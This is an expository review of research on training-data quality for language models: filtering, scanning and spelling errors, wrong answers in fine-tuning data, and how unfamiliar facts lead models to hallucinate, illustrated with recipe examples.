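Most of these experiments keep a small share of the pool, whereas cleaning usually removes a small share. If 5% of a million examples are defective, a perfect filter leaves 950,000. A random sample of 10,000 contains about 500 defective examples, but it can still train a better model than 10,000 defect-free examples chosen by a ranking method if those are too alike. A ranking method's failure to beat a random sample therefore doesn't show that defects are harmless.

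To test milder filtering in AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues lowered the rating cut-off from 4.5 to 4.0, which removed only the 13,000 or so lowest-rated examples. The resulting model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. It did worse than the model trained on the 9,229 examples that met the 4.5 cut-off, which they attribute to low-quality data. But ChatGPT had rated the 30,000 additional examples 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so by its standard few of them can have been badly wrong. The stricter selection probably helped mainly by favouring a style of answer that GPT-4 rates highly.

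Fan and colleagues left out several of their cleaning steps one at a time, but they do not report a run without the filter that removed 39,126 contradictory or unusable pairs. To measure the filter's effect, they would need one model trained with those pairs left in and another trained after removing 39,126 pairs at random. The second model is needed because removing any 5% of the data could change the score slightly.

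Selection seems to help more when a large share of the pool is broken. In Li and colleagues' experiments with web passages, adding top-rated pairs improved the model, but adding unselected ones did not. FoodSky's exam accuracy fell after unchecked pairs were added, which fits this pattern, though the new pairs also differed in other respects. Language models or paid annotators wrote most of the responses in Alpaca, Dolly, OpenHermes and WildChat, so although the responses contain mistakes, they contain hardly any navigation menus, advertisements or scanning errors. Good results from random selection on such pools are therefore weak evidence that it would work on raw recipe pages.

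### Pretraining without any filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, present evidence that even raw web text can be better than filtered text for pretraining. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters to it. The loosest kept 50% of the tokens and the strictest 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, for different numbers of steps, and compared the lowest loss achieved with each version on three cleaner collections of text.

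Filtering helped when models were small or training was short, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training steps did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. One reason is that filtering leaves less training data. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens repeats them about 700 times.

Larger models also tolerated junk that was added deliberately. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, presumably because shuffled text still shows which words occur together. Adding meaningless strings of letters did some harm, but less to larger models.

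They project that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest current training runs. They still expect filtering to help at ordinary amounts of compute. They also expect enough false statements to do harm, and suggest that unfiltered text works because the web contains relatively few. In a small check of facts from four subjects, web documents supported the correct answer at least ten times as often as they contradicted it.

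They did not test instruction tuning, but discarding data from a small dataset probably hurts there too. Fan and colleagues' results for TextbookReasoning fit this, since every subset performed worse than the full dataset.

The tolerance for junk is less likely to carry over to instruction tuning. A large model can learn from a shuffled document without writing shuffled text later, because the first few words of a document show which kind it is. That context is missing when the model predicts the first word, and there the models trained with shuffled text lost their advantage. In instruction tuning, the only context at the start of an answer is the request. If one page answers "How do I make pancakes?" with a clean recipe and another with a recipe interrupted by an advertisement, the request doesn't indicate which to produce, so the model learns to produce each some of the time. The same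 applies to two recipes with different amounts of salt.

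## Experiments with spelling mistakes and scanning errors

Researchers have measured how common surface noise (errors of form, such as misspellings) is in scanned books, and several teams have deliberately added it to training data. Most of their experiments add errors to the instructions, which the model only receives as input, and few add them to the responses it learns to produce.

### Typing errors, extraction errors and misread letters

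When people type, they often confuse words that sound alike, such as "flower" and "flour". *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) cites earlier research on Chinese text, in which sound-alike errors are about twice as common as look-alike errors. Scanning software instead confuses characters with similar shapes. In *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021), a study of scanned library books, the most common errors include confusing "j" with ";" and "l" with "!".

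Misread letters often produce strings that are not words, which a program can find more easily than an error that is itself a word, such as "flower" for "flour". Extraction errors are the most uniform. A scraper that loses the fraction slash on one page will lose it on every page that uses the same character, so a single rule can prevent the error if someone notices it in time.

Professional editing prevents many of these problems. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* contrasts user-written collections such as Recipe1M with recipes from the cooking programmes of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. NHK's editors follow guidelines that standardise quantities, sentence structure and the way each ingredient is written, which matters in Japanese because the same word can appear in different scripts. The contrast is based on these guidelines rather than a count of errors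 in both collections, so it doesn't show how much cleaner the NHK recipes are. The NHK collection is also much smaller than Recipe1M, but a developer could use its ingredient names to standardise user-written recipes.

### Error rates in scanned books

The usual measures are the character error rate and the word error rate. Both compare the scanned text with a correct transcription, as in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022), and give the share of characters or words that are wrong. If each character is wrong with probability c, independently of the others, a word of m letters contains an error with probability

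1 − (1 − c)^m

A low character error rate can still mean many damaged words. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that a recognition model tuned on eighteenth-century Russian print got 1.83% of characters and 7.82% of words wrong. If character errors were independent, 8.8% of five-letter words would be wrong, which is close to the reported figure. The paper also reports that 99.84% of lines had no errors, which can't be right if almost 8% of words are wrong. At a word error rate of 7.82%, a 150-word recipe would contain about 12 damaged words. If its quantities, times and temperatures contain 15 digits, and the software misreads digits independently and as often as letters, there is a 24% chance that at least one digit is wrong.

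Large collections rarely come with correct transcriptions, so their developers have to estimate how many words were misread in scanning. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, bases its estimate on words with suspicious features, such as a digit attached to a letter or four or more letters without a vowel. These made up 1.83% of the words in scanned texts and 0.26% in carefully transcribed ones. The difference, 1.57 percentage points, is the estimate of real scanning errors. It is probably too low, because a misreading that produces an ordinary word has none of these features.

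*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) gives two quality scores for about a million volumes from Harvard's library, and both average about 88 out of 100. One score comes from Google, which scanned the books, and the other depends on whether a language detector recognises passages as valid text, so an average of 88 does not mean that 12% of the words are wrong. The two scores differ by about 10 points for both eighteenth- and twentieth-century books, and the developers could not fully explain why.

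Newer recognition tools make fewer errors, but their errors can be harder to spot. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared a conventional recognition model with a vision-language model, which reads images and generates text much as a chatbot does. When the print was unclear, the vision-language model sometimes substituted a plausible word, which can change the meaning without leaving a visible error. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, had a similar problem when such tools inserted modern facts into pre-1931 texts.

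### Repairing the text and damaging it

Cleaning text with rules takes the fewest resources. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) rejoined words that the scanner had split and discarded fragments with many capitals or symbols. In *Institutional Books*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) rejoined hyphenated words and removed page numbers and running headers from the Harvard books. They chose not to correct individual misreadings, to stay faithful to the source.

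Lowry-Duda and colleagues also used two kinds of character normalisation. The mild kind removes differences that a reader can't see, such as two ways of storing "é". The strong kind also converts special characters to ordinary ones, and would turn "2½ cups" into "21⁄2 cups". They used the strong kind only to compare texts and never saved the result. Applying it to recipe training data would multiply some quantities by more than four. Other routine steps can also corrupt quantities. Many American cooks write "T" for tablespoon and "t" for teaspoon, so converting text to lower case cuts those amounts to a third. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* describes a preparation that removes all numbers, which would leave a recipe without quantities.

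A dictionary check replaces unknown words with similar known ones. This repairs "fl0ur", but it may also turn the Scottish "neeps" (swede or turnip) into "needs", and it is likely to do the most damage to recipes for regional dishes. Adding food terms and dialect words to the dictionary helps. Another option is to change only words that a separate model has marked as misread. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes such a model, trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had labelled the scanning errors.

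Language models can use the whole sentence to repair errors that a dictionary can't. In *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025), text-only models scored more than 14 points lower at finding Latin passages in raw scanned text than in text corrected by OpenAI's o1. Correction can therefore make a text easier for a model to read, but this result doesn't show that it preserves every number.

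Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, had ChatGPT clean text that scanning software had extracted from 29 medical textbooks. They prompted it to edit and refine each excerpt, delete sentences with hyperlinks, and leave out citations, but did not tell it to keep doses and units unchanged. They compared some of the results with the original PDFs and corrected errors where they could, but say others may remain. They don't report an error rate or how many passages they checked. To be 95% confident that fewer than one number in 1,000 had changed, they would have needed to check about 3,000 randomly chosen numbers and find no errors.

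One of the cleaned books has only 913 tokens, about the length of a two-page handout. It may have been that short to begin with, or extraction or cleaning may have lost most of it. Comparing each book's length before and after cleaning would take little work and would reveal such losses. Choi and colleagues did not train a model on the uncleaned books for comparison, though doing so might have shown little, because the textbooks supplied less than 1% of the tokens in a collection made up mostly of journal articles.

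Discarding damaged text avoids false corrections, but discarding it in larger units loses more good text. *Wieszcz-XIX* found no document that was mostly noise, so it removed lines instead of whole documents. Removing lines suits a novel better than a recipe, which may be useless without one of its ingredients.

For questions with a single correct answer, developers can discard question-answer pairs when an independent solution disagrees with the book. In *FlipVQA*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2025) extracted 83,834 pairs from scanned textbooks and exercise books. They had a language model solve each question, with up to five retries, and kept only solutions that matched the book's answer. If the scanner had turned an answer of 2.5 into 25, a correct solution would not match and they would probably have discarded the pair. This matters because they manually checked for structural errors, such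 as a question paired with the wrong answer, but ignored minor misreadings. The method can't check a recipe, because there is no single correct amount of sugar in a cake.

### A lost decimal point

Suppose an old cookbook has a bread recipe with 500 g of flour and 7.5 g of salt. The scanner misses the faint decimal point, so the scanned recipe calls for 75 g of salt, ten times too much. Only one character is missing, so the recipe's character error rate is close to zero. Rules for strange characters and dictionary checks don't detect the error, because "75" is a valid number.

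A check on proportions would catch this error. Salt in bread usually weighs about 2% of the flour, and here it weighs 15%, so a rule that flags anything above 4% would send the recipe to a reviewer. A language model would probably also detect the error, but it might change the amount to 10 g, the usual 2%, which would make good bread but wouldn't match the 7.5 g in the book.

If the scanner drops the decimal point from 2.5 g of yeast, the result is 25 g, which is far too much dried yeast but a normal amount of fresh yeast. When the recipe just lists "yeast", both the proportion check and the language model may accept the error, and the model might even change "yeast" to "fresh yeast". The only safe remedy is to look at the page again or compare another copy. Developers should therefore keep the scan and the uncorrected text, and check every changed number. A program can list these changes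 by comparing the numbers in the uncorrected and corrected text.

### Pretraining on badly scanned text

The largest reported effect of scanning errors comes from pretraining. Levine and colleagues built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. In separate experiments, they trained models on three versions of the same historical texts. A model trained on raw output from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Cleaning the scanned text with simple pattern rules raised this to about 70%.

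*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) seems to conflict with the talkie results. It added corrupted text to the training data of small GPT-2 models and found that they still predicted clean text well. But these models could learn spelling from the clean text in their training data, while a model trained only on scans has to learn it from damaged words. The measures also differ, since the talkie figures average 63 tests of ability and the GPT-2 result is a loss.

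Instruction tuning is closer to the mixed case, because a modern base model's pretraining data already contains the correct spelling of "flour" many times. A few thousand misspelt recipes are unlikely to stop the model from understanding text, though they could still change how it writes. Some of talkie's instruction-response pairs came from cookbooks, but Levine and colleagues measured the effect of scanning errors only in pretraining.

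### Errors in the instructions

Training on flawed instructions might help, because real users make mistakes too, and errors in prompts lower scores. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) suggests that scores fall partly because of how models divide text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelt version may break into several fragments that the model has rarely seen together.

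*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* tested whether training on instructions with errors makes models more tolerant of them. The researchers trained four base models on 122,806 pairs, varying the share of damaged instructions from none to all. They used six kinds of damage equally often: misspelling, shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words, and removing words like "the" and "of". Most of these affected a quarter of the words in an instruction. The table shows scores on tests in which every instruction was damaged in the same ways.

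| Model | MMLU, no tuning | MMLU, clean training | MMLU, damaged training | BBH, no tuning | BBH, clean training | BBH, damaged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

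Training on damaged instructions was better than training on clean ones in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the other. But most of the gains were below one point. The largest gain was for Qwen 7B on BBH, where the model did best with no instruction tuning.

Training on damaged instructions did little harm to scores on undamaged tests. Llama 70B scored 78.1 on MMLU after clean training and 78.6 after training with every instruction damaged, compared with 75.8 before tuning. Small differences like this are hard to interpret. Llama 8B's BBH score went from 63.0 to 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the share of damaged instructions rose in steps of 25 percentage points, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the damage.

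These tests may also be a poor way to detect harm. Qwen 7B scored 74.3 on MMLU with no tuning, with clean training and with fully damaged training, so instruction tuning made no difference to its score. Llama 8B scored 62.3 on BBH after training with all the words in every instruction shuffled, compared with 60.9 after training on the original instructions. The model can't have learned much from the wording of the shuffled instructions. The researchers left any text attached to an instruction intact, such as a paragraph to summarise, and the model may have inferred the task from that. A request like "How do I make pancakes?" has no attached text, so damage to the word "pancakes" could matter more.

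*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested the effect of typing errors alone by adding them to about 10% of the words in the inputs of up to 40% of the training examples. It tested three models on judging reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translation. At the 40% level, eight of the nine scores were within about two points of those after clean training. The ninth, for GPT-2 on questions, rose from 35.5 to 44.0, but it was 34.9 at the 30% level, so the 44.0 may be a misprint. Replacing 40% of the answers with wrong ones lowered all nine scores, in one case from 94.4 to 57.7. These results suggest that correcting typing errors in instructions should be a low priority, unless they hide what the user is asking for.

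### Errors in the responses

The clearest experiments on responses use an extreme kind of damage, reversed text. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, trained 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 pairs. They reversed the order of the letters in a share of the answers in some versions of the data, and the order of the words in others. With only 25% of the answers reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their own. When the researchers undid the reversal in the output, accuracy was close to zero for reversed letters and about 45% for reversed words. In an earlier study, *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (2024), training on clean answers first gave little protection, and no model got more than 6.4% of answers right after later training on reversed letters.

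The result at 25% is strange, because a model that had learned the mixture would reverse about a quarter of its answers. The training procedure may have given the reversed examples extra influence, for example by putting them last. In any case, reversal is a poor stand-in for misspelling because it applies one rule to a whole answer, while typing errors are scattered and varied.

A simple calculation suggests what ordinary misspellings would do. Suppose that 5% of the training answers have "flower" where they should have "flour", and the model learns exactly these probabilities. How often it repeats the mistake depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours probable words. At temperature T, the probability of the mistake is

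0.05^(1/T) / (0.05^(1/T) + 0.95^(1/T))

A model that misspells a word 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 would misspell it about 0.3% of the time at 0.5, and never if it always picks the most probable word. Scattered misspellings should therefore mostly disappear from its answers at low temperatures, while an error that appears in most of the training answers becomes more frequent. The lost fractions that Bień and colleagues found in most of the recipes they checked could be an error of this second kind, which is a reason to fix systematic extraction errors before scattered typing errors.

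*OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) provides some evidence from more realistic errors. It tuned a translation model on scanned text. Up to a character error rate of about 4%, the results were on average almost the same as with clean text. At 20%, wrong characters lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by about 6 points, while missing or extra characters lowered it by about 2. Developers usually add text in a single language by machine-translating it and training the model to recover the original. If the paper did this, the scanning errors were in the text the model learned to write. But BLEU gives a wrong quantity no more weight than any other wrong word, so 4% is not a safe limit for recipes.

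### The missing experiment on spelling correction

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of correcting spelling in scraped instruction data. Researchers could test this by paying editors to correct only the surface errors in 50,000 scraped recipe pairs. They would then train the same base model, with several random seeds, on four versions of the data: the original, one with only the instructions corrected, one with only the responses corrected, and one with both corrected. A fifth version, corrected by a language model, would show whether this cheaper method works as well as human editing.

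The tests should include the model's own spelling, because misspellings would hardly affect scores on a benchmark such as MMLU. If each model wrote 1,000 answers of 150 words, a drop in misspellings from 0.5% to 0.3% of words would mean about 450 errors instead of 750, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The researchers should also repeat some requests with typing errors and compare the quantities in the answers with checked recipes. Comparing quantities is most important for the version corrected by a language model, which might have perfect spelling but wrong quantities.

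## Experiments with wrong and unfamiliar facts

The statement "Searing a steak seals in its juices" is false, because the crust does not keep liquid in. Yet it would pass a spelling check, a topic filter and a duplicate finder, as would the pancake recipe's twelve teaspoons of salt. Factual noise is harder to remove than surface noise such as misspellings, which are usually visible in the text itself, because a developer can find a false statement only by comparing it with another source, such as a book, website or expert.

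### Ranking sources and comparing them

The check that takes the least work is to rank sources by reliability before reading them, as FoodEarth's developers did. Fan and colleagues chose textbooks for a similar reason, arguing that experts write them with care. But they collected the books by crawling the web for PDF files, and the filters they describe cover copyright restrictions, subject and academic level, not the author or publisher. Ranking sources also can't prevent errors introduced later, such as the false content that refinement added to some WebInstruct pairs.

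Developers can also keep a statement only if several sources agree on it. Suppose 5% of sites give a wrong amount of salt for a dish. If three sites work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and they would rarely all give the same wrong amount. If two of them copied the third, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 20.

Machine-written text makes this kind of dependence hard to detect. If fifty sites publish recipes by the same language model, they may all repeat its mistakes in different words, so a near-duplicate filter would count them as fifty separate sources. Anyone can also generate a cookbook and sell it as an e-book, and a ranking that puts books above websites would place it above a careful cook's blog. Fan and colleagues warn that AI-generated text now saturates the web, but they don't estimate how much there is or how often it is wrong.

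A machine-written recipe adds little independent evidence, even when it is no worse than a human one. A partial remedy is to count only books published and pages archived before late 2022, when ChatGPT made such text easy to produce.

### Retrieved evidence, language models and experts

Another approach is to look up each claim. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used a typical pipeline. A language model splits an answer into individual claims. For each claim, the pipeline finds five Wikipedia pages, cuts them into passages and keeps the five passages closest to the claim. GPT-4o mini then decides whether these passages support it.

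Each claim has to make sense on its own. An older splitting method, designed for biographies, often produced claims like "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. "Bake it for 40 minutes" would have the same problem in a recipe. When Becker and colleagues built training data this way, they used only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", so a true claim missing from Wikipedia counted as not supported. Many true claims about regional dishes would probably be rejected for this reason. Becker and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts were right.

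A language model can also judge statements without looking anything up. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two models judged the steps in mistaken solutions. Qwen3-32B got 3 of 200 labels wrong, and the older Qwen2.5-32B got 15 wrong. Even error rates this low matter when false claims are rare. Suppose 3% of 100,000 claims are false and a model errs equally often on true and false ones. At Qwen3's error rate of 1.5%, it would flag 2,955 false claims and 1,455 true ones, a precision of 67%. At the older model's 7.5%, precision would be 28%. Checking a cooking fact is also a different task from checking a step in a solution, and a model trained on web pages that repeat the myth that searing seals in juices may label it as true.

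Experts are better placed to catch such errors, but FoodEarth's three experts could hardly have read all of its 811,491 pairs closely. Experts may also disagree. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports that three experts sorted answers into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong with an agreement of 0.86 (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). This is high, but experts can agree and still be wrong. The paper also attributes the correctness labels to OpenAI, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed.

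### How many wrong answers a model tolerates

Ouyang and colleagues used these labelled answers to train GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. A language model then judged the trained models' answers to 100 new questions per subject, though the paper's tables list only about 50 answers for subtle errors in finance and health. The table shows the share of answers judged poor or dangerous.

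| Wrong answers in training | Code, obvious | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 6% | 56% | 22% | 41% | 10% |
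| 90% | 49% | 85% | 67% | 77% | 84% | 90% | 85% |

The paper's abstract describes 10–25% wrong data as dramatically harmful, but these results show almost no increase in bad answers in that range. Bad answers rise steeply above 50%. Subtle errors appear to do less harm than obvious ones at 50% and 75%, but the judge may have missed more of the subtle ones.

The share of answers rated excellent did fall when a small portion of the training answers were wrong. In finance, it fell from 89% before training to 16% after training with 10% obviously wrong answers. However, it was 17% when half the answers were wrong, so errors are unlikely to be the main cause. The training answers may have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. Training a model on only correct answers would have tested this, but Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-4o without any of this training to represent 100% correct data.

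The models also answered at temperature 0, which tends to hide mistakes that appear in only a minority of training answers, such as scattered misspellings. This could explain part of the steep rise above 50%. At a higher temperature, training data that is 25% wrong might do visible damage.

GPT-4o could probably already answer most of the questions correctly. The smaller models in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* had more to learn from their training data, and replacing 40% of the answers with wrong ones lowered all their scores. A model may also repeat particular errors from its training data. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that every error observed in a tuned adviser also occurred in its machine-written training data. The paper covers a single run and doesn't test whether the adviser did better on questions whose related training answers were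 right.

### Wrong solutions that improve a model

In mathematics, training on nothing but wrong solutions can make a model better. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each. It produced 22,222 solutions with the right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They trained separate copies of several models on each set. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The results were similar outside mathematics, as these averages over tests of general knowledge, science and programming show:

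| Model | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

The set of wrong solutions was 16% larger and presumably contained more attempts at hard problems, so the two sets differ in more than correctness. Still, the models clearly learned something useful from solutions with wrong final answers.

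Yu and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to reason, for example how to break a problem into parts and keep working through a long derivation. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of the training problems before training on wrong solutions to them and 34.6% afterwards, so it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers. Models also improved after training only on problems they could already solve.

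Most steps in a wrong solution are correct, according to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) supports the same explanation with an experiment that corrupted 4,618 correct solutions. Changing digits or final answers did little harm, but shuffling, deleting or inserting whole steps did a lot.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that wrong solutions written by a language model could be better training data for competition mathematics than correct ones written by people. From the start of training, the models being trained could predict the model-written solutions more easily than the human ones. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results, which suggests that part of the advantage came from familiar wording.

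Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three models solved 16–21% of the puzzles after training on wrong solutions and 34–38% after training on correct ones. They had solved almost none before training, so even the wrong solutions helped. Wrong solutions probably helped less because they don't show the model how to find a combination that works, which is the main thing it has to learn.

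Recipes are probably closer to Countdown than to long mathematical solutions. A model can often work out the right answer to an algebra problem after seeing a wrong one, but it can't work out how long a particular village ferments its cabbage.

A correct final answer can also accompany bad reasoning. When a model fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that training on such reasoning sharply lowered a model's accuracy, although every example passed a check of its final answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model trained on another model's medical reasoning. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the share of reasoning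 steps judged wrong, excluding uncertain cases, rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A cooking assistant could give a safe storage time for rice but a false reason for it.

### Facts the base model doesn't know

Even a true statement can cause trouble if the base model has never learned it. Research on this starts with an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to hallucinate, which means making plausible but false statements.

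They used short questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as where a person was born. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2 already knew, they asked each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

| Group | How the base model answered |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correctly when giving its most probable answer |
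| Maybe known | Sometimes correctly when giving its most probable answer |
| Weakly known | Correctly only when sampling less probable answers |
| Unknown | Never correctly |

They then trained the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were true. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned those too, and its accuracy on the separate questions fell.

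The relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × (known examples learned / all examples) − c × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Here a, b and c are positive numbers estimated from the results. The harm depends on how many unknown examples the model has learned, not how many the dataset contains, so stopping training early avoided most of it. Removing the unknown examples also worked. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" worked too, and kept accuracy stable on the questions the model still answered.

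Training on the maybe-known facts gave better results overall than training only on highly known ones, probably because it gave the model practice in recalling facts it did not reliably get right. The experiment used only one model and very short answers, so it was unclear how far the results would apply to ordinary instruction data.

### Replications and the cause of the errors

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested the models on other highly known facts. For the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on the test facts reached 93% in the first one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed high throughout.

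In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Llama 3 models answered factual questions best after training on only 240 examples. When they were trained on 1,920, their accuracy depended heavily on how well they already knew the facts in those examples.

The errors may occur because the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, because it runs out of room for facts, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To separate these causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points if the invented names looked real, but by no more than 4 if they were codes.

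Lack of room can't easily explain this, because the model learned equally many facts in both cases. A general habit of guessing can't either, because both sets were equally unfamiliar. In the researchers' simplified model of memory, the disturbance to an old fact depends on

S = M × average of ρ²

where M is the number of new facts and ρ is the overlap between the model's internal representations of a new subject and the old one. With 10,000 facts, making the names progressively more realistic increased the loss from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, as the formula would predict. By the same logic, learning about an unfamiliar dumpling could damage what a model knows about familiar ones with similar names.

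The damage also spreads between questions with similar wording. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They first taught a model about 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts were familiar. Training on a task with unfamiliar people lowered accuracy on that task by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 17–19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6–7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference.

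Unfamiliar facts did more harm when every question of one kind was about them. For example, the same number of university questions about unfamiliar people did more harm when there were no university questions about familiar people. A developer who adds a cookbook from an unfamiliar region should therefore include the same kinds of questions about familiar dishes.

### Training on unfamiliar facts with less damage

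Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to limit the loss. One is to update only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store many facts. The other is self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. In simplified form, the loss is

L = L(task) + λ × KL(earlier copy ‖ current model)

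KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the current model's token probabilities differ from those of the earlier copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier copy is the model after one epoch of training on known facts, when it had learned the question format but no new facts.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
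|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, standard training | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

Attention-only training suits developers who want to teach a style of answer and don't need to teach the facts, while self-distillation suits those who want to teach both. Standard training had a much smaller effect when the data was 15,000 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82.0% during training but fell to 79.5% by the end. With self-distillation it ended at 85.2%, and an LLM judge rated the model's answers slightly higher.

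Dang and colleagues' remedy is to put a small number of familiar examples at the end of training, which requires no change to the loss. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped less.

### Removing what the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues instead edited the training answers, using 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. For each claim that required knowledge, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each one twice. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that implied it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. About 21% of the 39,853 claims tested failed. GPT-5 mini then removed these claims from the answers, or wrote a refusal if too little was left.

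They compared this method with others by asking the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of false claims below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Written by the base model | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Written by the base model, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
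| Original, without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Original, without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

The recall test removed the most false claims, but the model trained this way also refused half the requests and gave half as many true claims. Its score on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, largely because refusals count as perfectly accurate. Removing improbable claims, an older and simpler method, cut false claims by about a third and lost almost no true ones, so it may be the better compromise for a cooking assistant.

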